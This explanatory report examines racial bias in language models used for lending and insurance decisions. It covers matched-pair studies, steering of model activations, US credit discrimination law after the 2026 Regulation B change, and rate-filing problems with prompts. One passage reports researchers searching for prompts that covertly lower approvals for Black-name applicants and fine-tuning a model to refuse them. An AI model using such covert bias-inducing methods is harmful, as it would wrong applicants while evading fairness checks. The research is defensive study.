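| Weak | -0.6 (35%) | -1.4 (20%) | Both refused |

Both groups have an approval rate of two in three, so a test of decisions finds nothing. Any of these ordinary changes would expose the difference:

- The lender adds "be cautious with unstable income", and every margin falls by 0.6. The middling application now has 0.6 with the white name and -0.2 with the Black name, so only the white applicant gets the loan.
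- The lender starts requiring a probability of at least 70% for automatic approval. The white applicant with the middling application passes at 77%, while the Black applicant goes to an underwriter at 60%.
- The provider releases a more generous model that raises every margin by 1. The weak application now has 0.4 with the white name and -0.4 with the Black name.

Two versions of an application get different decisions when the cutoff falls between their margins. Equal approval rates may mean that the margins are equal, or only that few pairs straddle the current cutoff. Sampling decisions in proportion to their probabilities would also expose the difference, because the middling applicant would get the loan in 77% of runs with one name and 60% with the other.

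In the mortgage experiment, the "use no bias" instruction eliminated the approval gap but not the interest rate gap, perhaps partly because an interest rate has no single cutoff.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured margins directly. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B on 65 yes-or-no scenarios, including loan applications, with and without the person's race and sex. Adding these details moved GPT-4.1's margin by 3.85 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. Much of that movement had no consistent direction, but both models favored Black people overall.

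Telling the models not to discriminate reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. It also increased the distance between GPT-4.1's answers and those it gave when it was not given the person's race or sex, from 3.85 to 4.85. Asking the model to answer as if it had never been given this information increased the distance to 9.24. An instruction can therefore make two groups' results more alike without producing the decisions the model would have made without the information.

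### Where a racial cue acts inside a model

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2024) argues that a lender should correct bias inside the model instead of relying on the prompt. The paper's June 2025 version tests five open models from 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Command R and Command R+. Cook and Kazinnik created 197 invented mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those of real applicants. Each model quoted an interest rate for every applicant twice, with only the racial cue changed.

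When the prompt stated race, all five models quoted Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. Another version instead signaled race through attendance at Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, which has very few Black students. The average differences were then 1 to 16 basis points. Religion could explain part of this difference, because nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon.

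To find where the cue acts, the researchers looked at the models' layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Cook and Kazinnik

1. wrote pairs of sentences about loan applicants that differed only in the words "Black" and "white";
2. recorded every layer's output for both sentences in each pair;
3. subtracted one set of outputs from the other;
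4. extracted the main pattern that the differences had in common, which they call a control vector.

In Mistral, the pattern for approvals was strongest in the last few layers. For interest rates, it was also strong in very early layers. The university names activated the same pattern as the words for race, which suggests that the model associates the universities with racial groups.

They then added a multiple of this pattern to the layers' outputs while the model was quoting rates, and searched for the strength that brought the two groups' rates closest together. These are the average differences between paired rates, in basis points, counting differences in either direction:

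| Model | Race stated: before | After | University named: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Across these tests and a set with shorter prompts, bias fell by about a third on average, but no model reached zero. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strength using the same applicants they used to measure the result.

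Cook and Kazinnik worry that a "use no bias" instruction masks bias and leaves its cause in place. They compare it to asking a supplier for products labeled defect-free without inspecting the factory. Their worry is plausible, but they did not test such an instruction. Finding a pattern that represents race inside a model does not establish bias, since any model that can distinguish "Black" from "white" must represent the difference somehow.

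The results do show how easily a prompt's wording can change the racial gap in quoted rates. When the prompt gave only race and a credit score, Mistral quoted Black applicants rates 31 basis points higher if it was assigned the role of a white loan officer, and 37 basis points lower if the officer was Black. With fuller applications, the rates were 14 basis points higher with the white officer and 7 basis points higher with the Black officer.

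### Equal decisions from a model that still represents race

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England, examines models that pass a matched-pair test. The researchers created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, had to answer A for approval or B for refusal.

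The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name. The margins did not differ significantly either, so this model did not have the hidden gap in the invented example, though it could still have a bias that these measures don't detect.

Tripathy and Buckmann compared the internal states for the two names at each layer. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 units in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only about 1% of the size of the state itself. To find out whether it could affect a decision, they added it to the state of individual applications:

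```
new state = old state + strength × (average Black-name state - average white-name state)
```

The researchers started with 32 approved applications with white names. Adding the difference in the middle layers at a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing Black-name applications in the opposite direction had little effect. Refused applications rarely became approvals when pushed in either direction.

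The asymmetry in the paper's full title is that, in Gemma, the internal signal for a Black name could turn an approval into a denial, but the signal for a white name could not readily turn a denial into an approval. The researchers could not have seen this in the decisions, which were equal. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, the intervention worked mainly on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, it disrupted the model too much to give a reliable result.

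A strength of 40 means adding 40 times the average difference between the names, far more than a real name would cause. Adding 40 times the difference between names of the same racial group changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the push was weaker, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a large disturbance. The weak response to a push in the opposite direction is better evidence that the content of the signal matters.

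Two further tests did not need such an intervention. In the first, Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for prompts that would lower approvals for applicants with Black names without asking for racial bias. The best prompts from four attempts produced approval gaps of 2 to 28 percentage points on new applications. In the second, training fewer than 6,000 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs made the model refuse Black applicants far more often. The researchers designed both tests to create bias, so the results show that this is possible, but not how often a lender would do it by accident.

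### Does internal bias matter if the decisions are equal?

There is a good argument that bias remaining inside a model does not matter if the model's decisions are fair. Applicants are harmed by refusals and higher prices, not by the model's internal representations. A model may also need to represent race for legitimate work, such as recognizing a discrimination complaint in a customer's letter. If a lender has thoroughly tested its own prompt and found equal decisions and prices, applicants have no reason to complain that a researcher could force a different result by altering the model's internal state.

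That argument holds only while the system stays the same, but lenders edit prompts and move cutoffs, and providers replace models. The hiring experiments are the most relevant warning, because ordinary details about an employer were enough to bring gaps back. Unequal margins are a more immediate concern than internal differences because they can become unequal decisions when only the cutoff changes. Internal bias is best treated as a risk that calls for repeated testing, and it is weak evidence that anyone has already been harmed.

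### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove race and signals of race from the input | Software that edits the file before the model reads it | Universities, addresses and other details can still reveal race |
| Add an instruction | One sentence in the prompt | The effect varies by model and wording, and other answers may change |
| Alter the model's internal activity | An open model and specialist staff | Gaps shrink but may remain, and the model may become less capable |
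| Test outcomes | Many matched pairs, including borderline files, run through the firm's own system | It finds a gap without fixing it, and covers only the version tested |

Removing sensitive information should usually come before instructing the model to be fair, because a model cannot react to a fact it never receives. In the neighborhood experiment, none of the three instructions completely removed the signal from the percentage of minority residents, but deleting that line would have. Real files are harder to clean. Karvonen and Marks found that college affiliation alone could bias hiring decisions on résumés without names.

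Language models are also unreliable at removing race and sex from a case. Christian and Mazor let models send a cleaned version of a scenario to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 removed every direct mention of them but left gendered pronouns in 33% of the versions it sent. Qwen left them in 78%. Ordinary code can replace names and pronouns more reliably, but a person may still need to check a bank statement that shows donations to a particular church.

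Internal interventions differ in whether they require a lender to treat racial groups differently. Cook and Kazinnik changed the model's activity for only one racial group at a time. To copy them, a lender would have to know each applicant's race and process the groups differently, which creates a legal problem. Karvonen and Marks applied the same edit to everyone. They measured how far the model's state leaned toward one group and moved it to the midpoint between the two. This kept gaps below 2.5% in all their hiring tests, and lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by anywhere from under 0.5% to 3.7%. No comparable result exists for lending, and customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude can't make the edit.

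An instruction is easy to add, so it is worth trying in addition to removal, provided the lender tests the exact wording with its own model and files. The test should compare approval rates, prices and, where available, probabilities between groups, and before and after the change. Otherwise, a lender could adopt wording like the ECOA instruction in the mortgage experiment, which narrowed the gap between groups but raised the average rate for both. The lender should test again after any change to the prompt, model or cutoff.

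## What does credit discrimination law require of a prompted decision?

A lender may not treat an applicant worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, whether a clerk, a scoring model or a prompted language model makes the decision. The law is less clear about neutral rules that exclude one group more than another. In July 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination stopped allowing claims against such rules, but mortgage law and some state laws still allow them.

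### Two federal acts

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to every kind of credit, including business loans. The Fair Housing Act applies to loans for buying, building or repairing a home and to loans secured by one. A mortgage falls under both acts, which protect different characteristics. The personal loan in the invented rule from the first section falls only under ECOA.

| Characteristic | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
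|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Age, if the applicant can legally sign a contract | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | Yes | No |
| Good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Yes | No |
| Disability | No | Yes |
| Having children in the household | No | Yes |

Regulation B, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements ECOA, also has detailed rules on how a lender may use personal information, and several matter when a model reads an applicant's documents. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, so a letter about a recent divorce can't count against someone merely because the marriage ended. The lender must assess income from part-time work or public assistance on the applicant's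 actual circumstances, not on group statistics. It may not assume that a woman will have children and lose income. If the prompt doesn't mention these rules, the model may rely on associations from its training text.

Age has its own rule. A lender may use it as a predictive factor in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", provided that applicants aged 62 or over are treated at least as well as younger ones. Such a system must be fitted to data on past applicants and checked regularly. The regulation calls any other system judgmental, and in those a lender may consider age only to assess something else, such as whether income will last until the loan is repaid. A plain-language rule in a prompt is not fitted to repayment data, so it most likely counts as judgmental. If so, a prompt could lawfully tell the model to "check whether income continues after retirement"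 but not to "be cautious with applicants over 65".

### What an approval ratio can prove

The most direct proof of disparate treatment is a policy or remark that openly uses a protected characteristic. More often, a claimant compares two similar applicants who got different results. CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives the example of a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similar minority applicant. The lender then needs a legitimate reason for the difference, and it loses if that reason is a pretext.

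To prove disparate impact, a claimant must show that a neutral policy causes worse results for a protected group. The lender can defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need for it, but may still lose if another practice would meet that need with less harm to the group.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another:

```
approval ratio = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75
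```

Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and many lenders use the same figure, but neither lending act sets such a threshold. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. In this invented case, the lender approves 80% of applicants whose debt payments are at or below 43% of income and 20% of those above, regardless of group.

| Debt payments | Approved in the first group | Approved in the second group |
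|---|---|---|
| At or below 43% of income | 640 of 800 | 400 of 500 |
| Above 43% of income | 80 of 400 | 140 of 700 |
| All applicants | 720 of 1,200 (60%) | 540 of 1,200 (45%) |

The whole gap comes from the 43% limit, because more applicants in the second group exceed it. These figures therefore give no sign of disparate treatment. They could be used to begin a disparate impact claim against the limit, but settling the claim would also take evidence on whether the limit predicts default and whether another limit would do as well. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same ratio would mean 12 approvals against 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

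A ratio above 0.80 can be just as misleading. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's approval rates of 96% and 87% give a ratio of 0.91, even though the race label caused the difference.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, meaning liability for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective July 21, removed that language. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A neutral criterion violates the act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

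The rule followed an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's legal argument, however, rests mainly on the wording of the act:

1. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people who take them, if that reading fits the statute's purpose.
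2. The Fair Housing Act has such text. It forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.
3. ECOA forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and has no comparable phrase.
4. The old effects test relied on congressional committee reports, which can't outweigh the text that Congress enacted.

The weak point in the third step is section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers lending. It also simply forbids a business to "discriminate" because of race, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation, and that a nearby exemption for real estate appraisers would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA has no such exemption. But Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it wrote section 805, as the CFPB acknowledges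 in a footnote, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant. The objection based on section 805(a) seems the hardest of the textual objections to answer.

Opponents also point to ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional and so suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the wording may refer to degrees of intent, including reckless disregard for the law.

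Earlier court decisions don't settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding. The agency gives the first two rulings little weight because the courts did not analyze the statute's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of the rulings on other grounds.

The policy dispute is largely about what lenders do to avoid disparate-impact liability. The CFPB fears that they will adjust policies to balance results by race, which could raise constitutional problems, or avoid new methods that might widen access to credit. It also says liability could burden the developers and users of AI. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), a submission opposing the change, responds that looking for disparate impact doesn't require a lender to disadvantage anyone,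 and that the agency had no concrete example of the harm it described. Other opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a complex model makes the decision. This objection is especially strong for prompted decisions, because the result may be biased even if the person who wrote the prompt was not.

### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits ask federal courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two firms that sell fair lending analysis, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule misreads ECOA and that the CFPB did not follow proper procedure. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed. The two firms have a commercial interest in the case because lenders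 buy their services partly to find and reduce disparate impact.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders are subject to the new text unless a court sets it aside. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. According to the same publication, an appeal is likely whoever wins, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

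The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations brought the second case on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit challenges the removal of disparate impact along with two other changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and the other restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

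### Where disparate impact still applies

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as the CFPB did. Berry (2026) reported the change in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But agencies decide only which cases they will bring. Applicants can still sue under either act, and judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

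| Claim against a US lender | Position since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, any loan | Settled: unlawful under ECOA, and for home loans also under the Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact, home loan | Settled: the Supreme Court has recognized the claim under the Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact, other loan, brought by the CFPB or FTC | The agencies do not bring such claims |
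| Disparate impact, other loan, brought by an applicant under ECOA | Disputed: Regulation B rejects the claim, but the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Disparate impact under state law | Depends on the state and the type of loan |

A lender sued over a car loan or credit card has a further defense. ECOA protects creditors that act in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes that rule down. Decisions made now might therefore be safe from later disparate impact claims. A claimant could answer that a lender doesn't "conform" to the new rule by adopting a practice the rule merely declines to forbid. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so the argument could matter for some time.

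State law can prohibit more than federal law does. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending. California's housing discrimination statute forbids home finance practices that have an unjustified discriminatory effect, but the Unruh Act, the state's general civil rights law for businesses, usually requires proof of intentional discrimination. A national lender that uses one prompt for personal loans may therefore face a disparate impact claim in one state but not in another.

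### Four kinds of prompt

The clearest violation is a prompt that gives the applicant's race and asks the model to take it into account. Regulation B forbids creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. A prompt that merely includes a line such as "Race: Black", as in the mortgage experiment, is nearly as hard to defend. A lender that claimed the model was supposed to ignore the line would have to explain why the prompt included it. Mortgage lenders collect race data for government reporting, so their software should keep that field out of the prompt.

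A neutral instruction can also work as a proxy. Take "be cautious with applicants who regularly send money abroad". This could exclude many immigrants, and the legal result depends on the loan and on the reason for the instruction:

- If the lender wrote it to keep out people of a certain national origin, it is disparate treatment for any loan.
- If the lender wrote it because such payments reduce what an applicant can afford, the current Regulation B allows it for a personal loan.
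- For a mortgage, the second lender could still face a disparate impact claim. It would have to show why the instruction is needed when it could simply count the payments as monthly expenses.

The proxy rule is harder to apply when software writes the prompt. A lender might let a program try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that best predicts repayment. That wording might exclude one group by relying on a proxy, even though nobody designed it to. The main question could then become what the person who chose to use it knew about its effects.

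A fairness instruction such as "Use no bias in making this decision" is lawful because it tells the model to disregard protected characteristics, which the law already requires. Telling the model to "Give Black applicants the benefit of the doubt" makes it consider race, which the law prohibits even when the motive is good. A commercial lender can't easily avoid this prohibition by setting up a special program, because the 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The same prohibition would apply to Cook and Kazinnik's method of altering a model's activity for only one racial group.

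A lawful instruction may help show that the lender did not intend to discriminate, but it doesn't excuse a policy of treating applicants differently.

The fourth kind of prompt does not include race, but the model infers it from a name. This is probably the most common situation, and the law on it is the least certain.

### Can there be disparate treatment if nobody intended it?

Suppose a lender runs matched pairs of applications through its prompt and finds that the model approves fewer applicants with typically Black names. Nobody at the lender intended this, and the written rule is the same for everyone.

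If a model treats two applicants differently when they match in everything but a protected trait, there is a strong case for calling it disparate treatment. Regulation B's official commentary still describes such treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), defines discriminating against an applicant as treating that person less favorably than others. The matched pair provides the similar applicant whom claimants usually struggle to find, so the lender can't attribute the difference to income, debts or savings.

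The lender's best answer is that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent or motive, as the Supreme Court described it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case. A model has no motive in the legal sense, and the lender had no discriminatory one. The lender could add that its prompt is a neutral criterion, which the new Regulation B forbids only when someone deliberately uses it as a proxy. But a criterion is not neutral if the model interprets "savings" differently for applicants with different names.

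One group of commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but the CFPB left the matter to the courts. A matched-pair gap is better evidence than the imbalances the commenters had in mind, though no court is known to have decided whether it is enough to establish disparate treatment. A gap clearly larger than random variation is probably evidence of disparate treatment, but a court could still reject the claim if the lender neither knew nor had reason to know about the gap.

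That defense weakens once the lender has found a gap, because it would struggle to call later refusals accidental if it kept using the same prompt. In its discussion of punitive damages, the CFPB itself describes reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behavior.

ECOA gives some protection to lenders that test their own decisions for discrimination. If the lender corrects any likely violation, the results of a self-test are privileged, so agencies and claimants generally cannot obtain them. To qualify, the test must produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files. Running copies of applications with changed names through the model seems to qualify, but calculating approval rates from past decisions does not.

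An individual applicant has a further difficulty, because an average gap doesn't show that race affected one particular refusal. Sometimes the numbers come close. In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, the model refused about 13% of applicants labeled Black, and the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points. At least this share of the refused applicants would have been approved with the label "white":

```
8.5 / 13 ≈ 65%
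```

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. 65% meets that standard, though a judge may want evidence about the applicant's own file. The obvious way to get that evidence is to run the file through the model many times under each name.

Applicants can challenge unintentional discrimination more easily under British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, even without a discriminatory motive. The act also covers indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, for all kinds of consumer credit, so Britain has no equivalent of the 2026 change in the United States.

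### Less discriminatory alternatives when rewording is cheap

The former commentary to Regulation B allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. That passage has been removed, but a similar test remains for home loans. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a claimant can defeat a lender's justification by showing an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the lender's legitimate needs. No federal statute requires lenders to search for such an alternative, but a lender that hasn't searched risks first learning of one from a claimant.

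The search can mean refitting a scoring model many times, while for a prompt it can mean changing a sentence and rerunning past applications. For example, a mortgage lender might try three versions of the invented rule.

| What the prompt requires | Approval rates in the two groups | Ratio | Expected defaults among approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of payments in bank deposits | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 4.0% |
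| Six months, counting retirement accounts too | 62% and 53% | 0.85 | 4.0% |
| Three months, counting retirement accounts too | 66% and 62% | 0.94 | 5.5% |

The lender would have a hard time rejecting the second version, since it approves more people in both groups at the same risk. The third raises defaults, so the lender can argue that it doesn't serve the same need. A claimant would reply that the lender could charge slightly more for the added risk, and a court would have to decide whether that is a real alternative.

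Unlike coded rules, two prompts with exactly the same meaning can lead to different decisions, as the consistency tests showed. If one wording produces a wider gap between groups, it is hard to see what business need could justify keeping it. This argument is not yet law, but it follows from the existing test, and it is stronger because another wording is easy to try.

Searching over prompt wordings is easy, but the results can mislead. If a lender tries 50 wordings on the same applications, the smallest gap between groups will probably be partly luck, so the lender should test that wording on new applications. It should also check which individual decisions change, because a wording that helps one group on average may still reject people whom the old wording approved.

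The remaining dispute is whether a lender may choose a wording because of its effect on racial groups. The CFPB's concern about balancing results suggests that this carries some risk. In *Ricci*, a city threw out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Choosing a neutral rule in advance and applying it equally to everyone is easier to defend, because the lender is not taking away a result that an applicant has already earned. The choice would be easier still to defend if the lender could show that the new wording predicts repayment at least as well as the old one.

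To compare wordings, the lender needs to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders usually have this information, but Regulation B stops most other lenders from asking for it, so those lenders estimate race from names and addresses. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing this to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency has no authority over other discrimination laws.

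## May an insurer select and price customers with a prompt?

US law does not forbid insurers from selecting and pricing customers with a prompt. But an insurer that has filed its rates must charge the price its filing produces, which is hard to guarantee when a prompt sets the price. Selecting customers with a prompt is usually easier to defend than pricing them with one, because states control prices more closely than underwriting rules.

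### How insurance law differs from credit law

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states, so insurance has no general federal counterpart to ECOA. Federal law still governs some products. The Affordable Care Act, for example, lets insurers vary the premiums of individual health plans only by age, tobacco use, location and family size.

Under insurance law, insurers are also expected to distinguish between people by risk. In most states, an auto insurer may charge a 20-year-old man more than a 20-year-old woman if its data show that men of that age cost more. A lender that set interest rates this way would violate ECOA, even if its data supported the difference.

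States usually require that home and auto insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate produces an unreasonable profit, and an inadequate one is too low to cover expected claims and expenses. Unfair discrimination means charging or treating people differently when their expected risk is the same, or using a forbidden factor. On the traditional reading, a permitted factor that predicts claims is fair even if one racial group pays more because of it.

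States forbid rating factors one at a time. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) reports one such proposal, from September. California already treats the use of any unapproved criterion in auto rates as unfair discrimination. An auto pricing prompt that told the model to "consider everything relevant in the file" would therefore be unlawful there, even if the resulting prices predicted claims well.

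### What an insurer must charge after filing

A rate filing contains base rates, factors that raise or lower them, rules for applying the factors, and supporting evidence. Some states must approve a filing before the insurer can use it, while others let the insurer use the rates as soon as it files them, or file them shortly after it starts using them. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *3 Colo. Code Regs. § 702-5-1-10-2*, which covers home and auto insurance, an insurer must use its filed rates until another filing replaces them.

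Take an invented home insurer with a base rate of $800, a factor of 1.2 for the territory and a factor of 0.9 for a well-maintained house:

```
premium = 800 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 864
```

Every owner with this combination pays $864. The filing also has a factor of 1.0 for average maintenance, which gives $960, and 1.1 for poor maintenance, which gives $1,056.

Now suppose the insurer has a language model read the inspector's notes and choose the maintenance factor, and that for a well-maintained house the model returns 0.9 in 97% of runs and 1.0 in the rest. Among the owners of 10,000 identical houses, about 300 would each pay $96 too much, or about $28,800 in total. They could complain that the insurer did not charge its filed rate and that it charged other people less for the same risk. Undercharging is also a problem, because $864 is the wrong premium for a house whose filed premium is $960.

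What the insurer would have to file depends on how much the model decides. No published rule appears to settle this for prompts, so the points below are inferences from how filings work.

| What the model does | What the insurer would probably have to file |
|---|---|
| Extracts facts, such as the roof's age, so that code can choose the factor | The factors and the coded criteria |
| Applies written criteria and chooses a factor | The factors, the criteria and evidence that the model follows them |
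| Judges maintenance by its own standards | The factors, the prompt, the model version and settings, and evidence that its judgments predict claims |

The last design is the hardest to file because a regulator could not work out a customer's premium from the documents. The closest precedent is schedule rating in commercial insurance. Under a filed schedule rating plan, an underwriter may adjust a premium within a limit, often 25% either way, for features such as the condition of the premises, and must keep evidence for the adjustment. A prompt that recommended these adjustments would fit existing practice better than one that chose a home insurance factor, because home insurance filings normally leave no such discretion.

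### Is a reworded prompt a new rate?

Rewording a prompt probably changes the filed rate if the prompt defines the rating factor. If the filing specifies only that a model will judge maintenance, the prompt's wording is the rating rule, and changing it changes the rule. But if the filing defines a well-maintained house as one with a roof under 15 years old and no open defects, rewording the prompt to follow that definition more closely would correct errors without changing the filed rate.

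A new model version raises the same problem even if the prompt doesn't change. In Han's test, a later release of Claude Opus matched the first release on only 91% of decisions. If an update moved 9% of the 10,000 houses up or down by one maintenance level, 900 owners would get a different premium without a new filing.

Insurers already face this issue with credit-based insurance scores, which they buy from outside companies. Filings generally identify the version of the score, and an insurer that wants to use a new version files the change. If regulators treat language models the same way, an insurer whose provider withdraws the filed version would need a new filing, and possibly approval, before it could use the replacement.

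According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, the rating agency AM Best told regulators at the NAIC's summer 2026 meeting that prompt changes and vendor updates are among the control problems of generative AI.

### Accepting and refusing applicants

States regulate underwriting rules less uniformly than rates. Many let insurers keep the rules private unless an examiner asks, but some require a filing. Texas requires auto and home insurers to file their underwriting guidelines and update the filing whenever the guidelines change. Its definition covers written, oral and electronic rules for accepting or rejecting applicants, so it almost certainly covers a prompt. An insurer that adjusted its prompt every week would have to update its filing each time.

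When an insurer has several price tiers, selecting customers also means pricing them. Suppose the home insurer has a preferred program with a base rate of $800 and a standard program with a base rate of $1,000. With the same two factors, the premium is $864 in the preferred program and $1,080 in the standard program. A prompt that only decides "preferred" or "standard" therefore changes the price by $216. States generally treat the criteria for placing customers in such tiers as rating rules, which the insurer must file.

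### Turning a description into a price

A language model can also contribute to a price without choosing a category. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, by Blier-Wong and Kusmenko of the University of Toronto, tests a system in which the model turns a description of a driver into numbers and an ordinary statistical model uses those numbers to predict claims. It works as follows:

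1. A fixed template turns nine facts about the policy into text, including the driver's age, the region, the vehicle's age and the bonus-malus score, a French rating that rises after claims.
2. An embedding model, the kind of language model that turns text into numbers for retrieval, converts the description into a list of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers.
3. A statistical method called principal component analysis compresses the list to 12, 48 or 192 numbers that capture the main differences between policyholders.
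4. A scoring model fitted to past claims gives each of these numbers a weight.

With the compressed numbers written as z and their weights as w, the prediction is

```
expected claims per year = e^(c + w1 × z1 + w2 × z2 + ...)
```

This predicts only how often a driver will claim, so an insurer would still have to account for the cost of claims, its expenses and its profit.

The method is meant to capture combinations of facts. An 18-year-old with a powerful car in a dense city may be riskier than those three facts suggest separately. A standard pricing formula misses this extra risk unless an actuary adds a term for the combination, but the embedding may already reflect it.

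Blier-Wong and Kusmenko used 676,782 French car insurance policies and kept 100,000 of them for testing. They measured prediction error with Poisson deviance, for which lower is better.

| Policies used to fit the model | Standard formula | Best formula using text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.208 | 0.359 |
| 10,000 | 0.337 | 0.318 |
| 500,000 | 0.321 | 0.312 |

The text helped most when there was little data, but the standard formula had 48 terms, far too many for 500 policies, and a careful actuary would have used a simpler one. With 500,000 policies, the text reduced the error by 2.8%. Boosted decision trees, a conventional method, reduced it by 2.1% using the original data and no language model. The comparison also slightly favors the text because the table shows whichever of 12 versions did best on the test data. Training the embedding model further on claims and adding the original facts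 back in brought the reduction to 3.6%. Even 1% can be worth a lot of money across a large portfolio, according to the paper.

For a rate filing, this system has an advantage over asking a model for a price. It generates no text, so it avoids most of the run-to-run variation described earlier, and the insurer can file the weights. But the template is part of the rate in this system, so a reworded template is clearly a new rate. The researchers tried six layouts and had to fit a new formula for each one, because changing the layout changes the numbers that the weights apply to.

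The prices are also hard to explain. The compressed numbers don't correspond to facts about the driver, so a regulator could not tell from the weights how age affects the premium. Removing the driver's age from the text made predictions slightly more accurate, while removing it from the standard formula made them less accurate.

### What happened when the text included an irrelevant line

The researchers added one line to each of the 100,000 test descriptions, leaving the fitted formula unchanged, to see how the system reacts to information that should not affect a price. The last column applies the average increase to the $864 premium from the earlier example, assuming the premium rises in proportion to expected claims.

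| Line added | Average increase in predicted claims | New premium |
|---|---|---|
| Race: White | 14.6% | $990 |
| Race: Black | 12.8% | $975 |
| Favorite color: blue | 16.1% | $1,003 |
| Policyholder height: 175 cm | 20.9% | $1,045 |

Raising the bonus-malus score by 10 points, which should matter, had a smaller effect than either race line.

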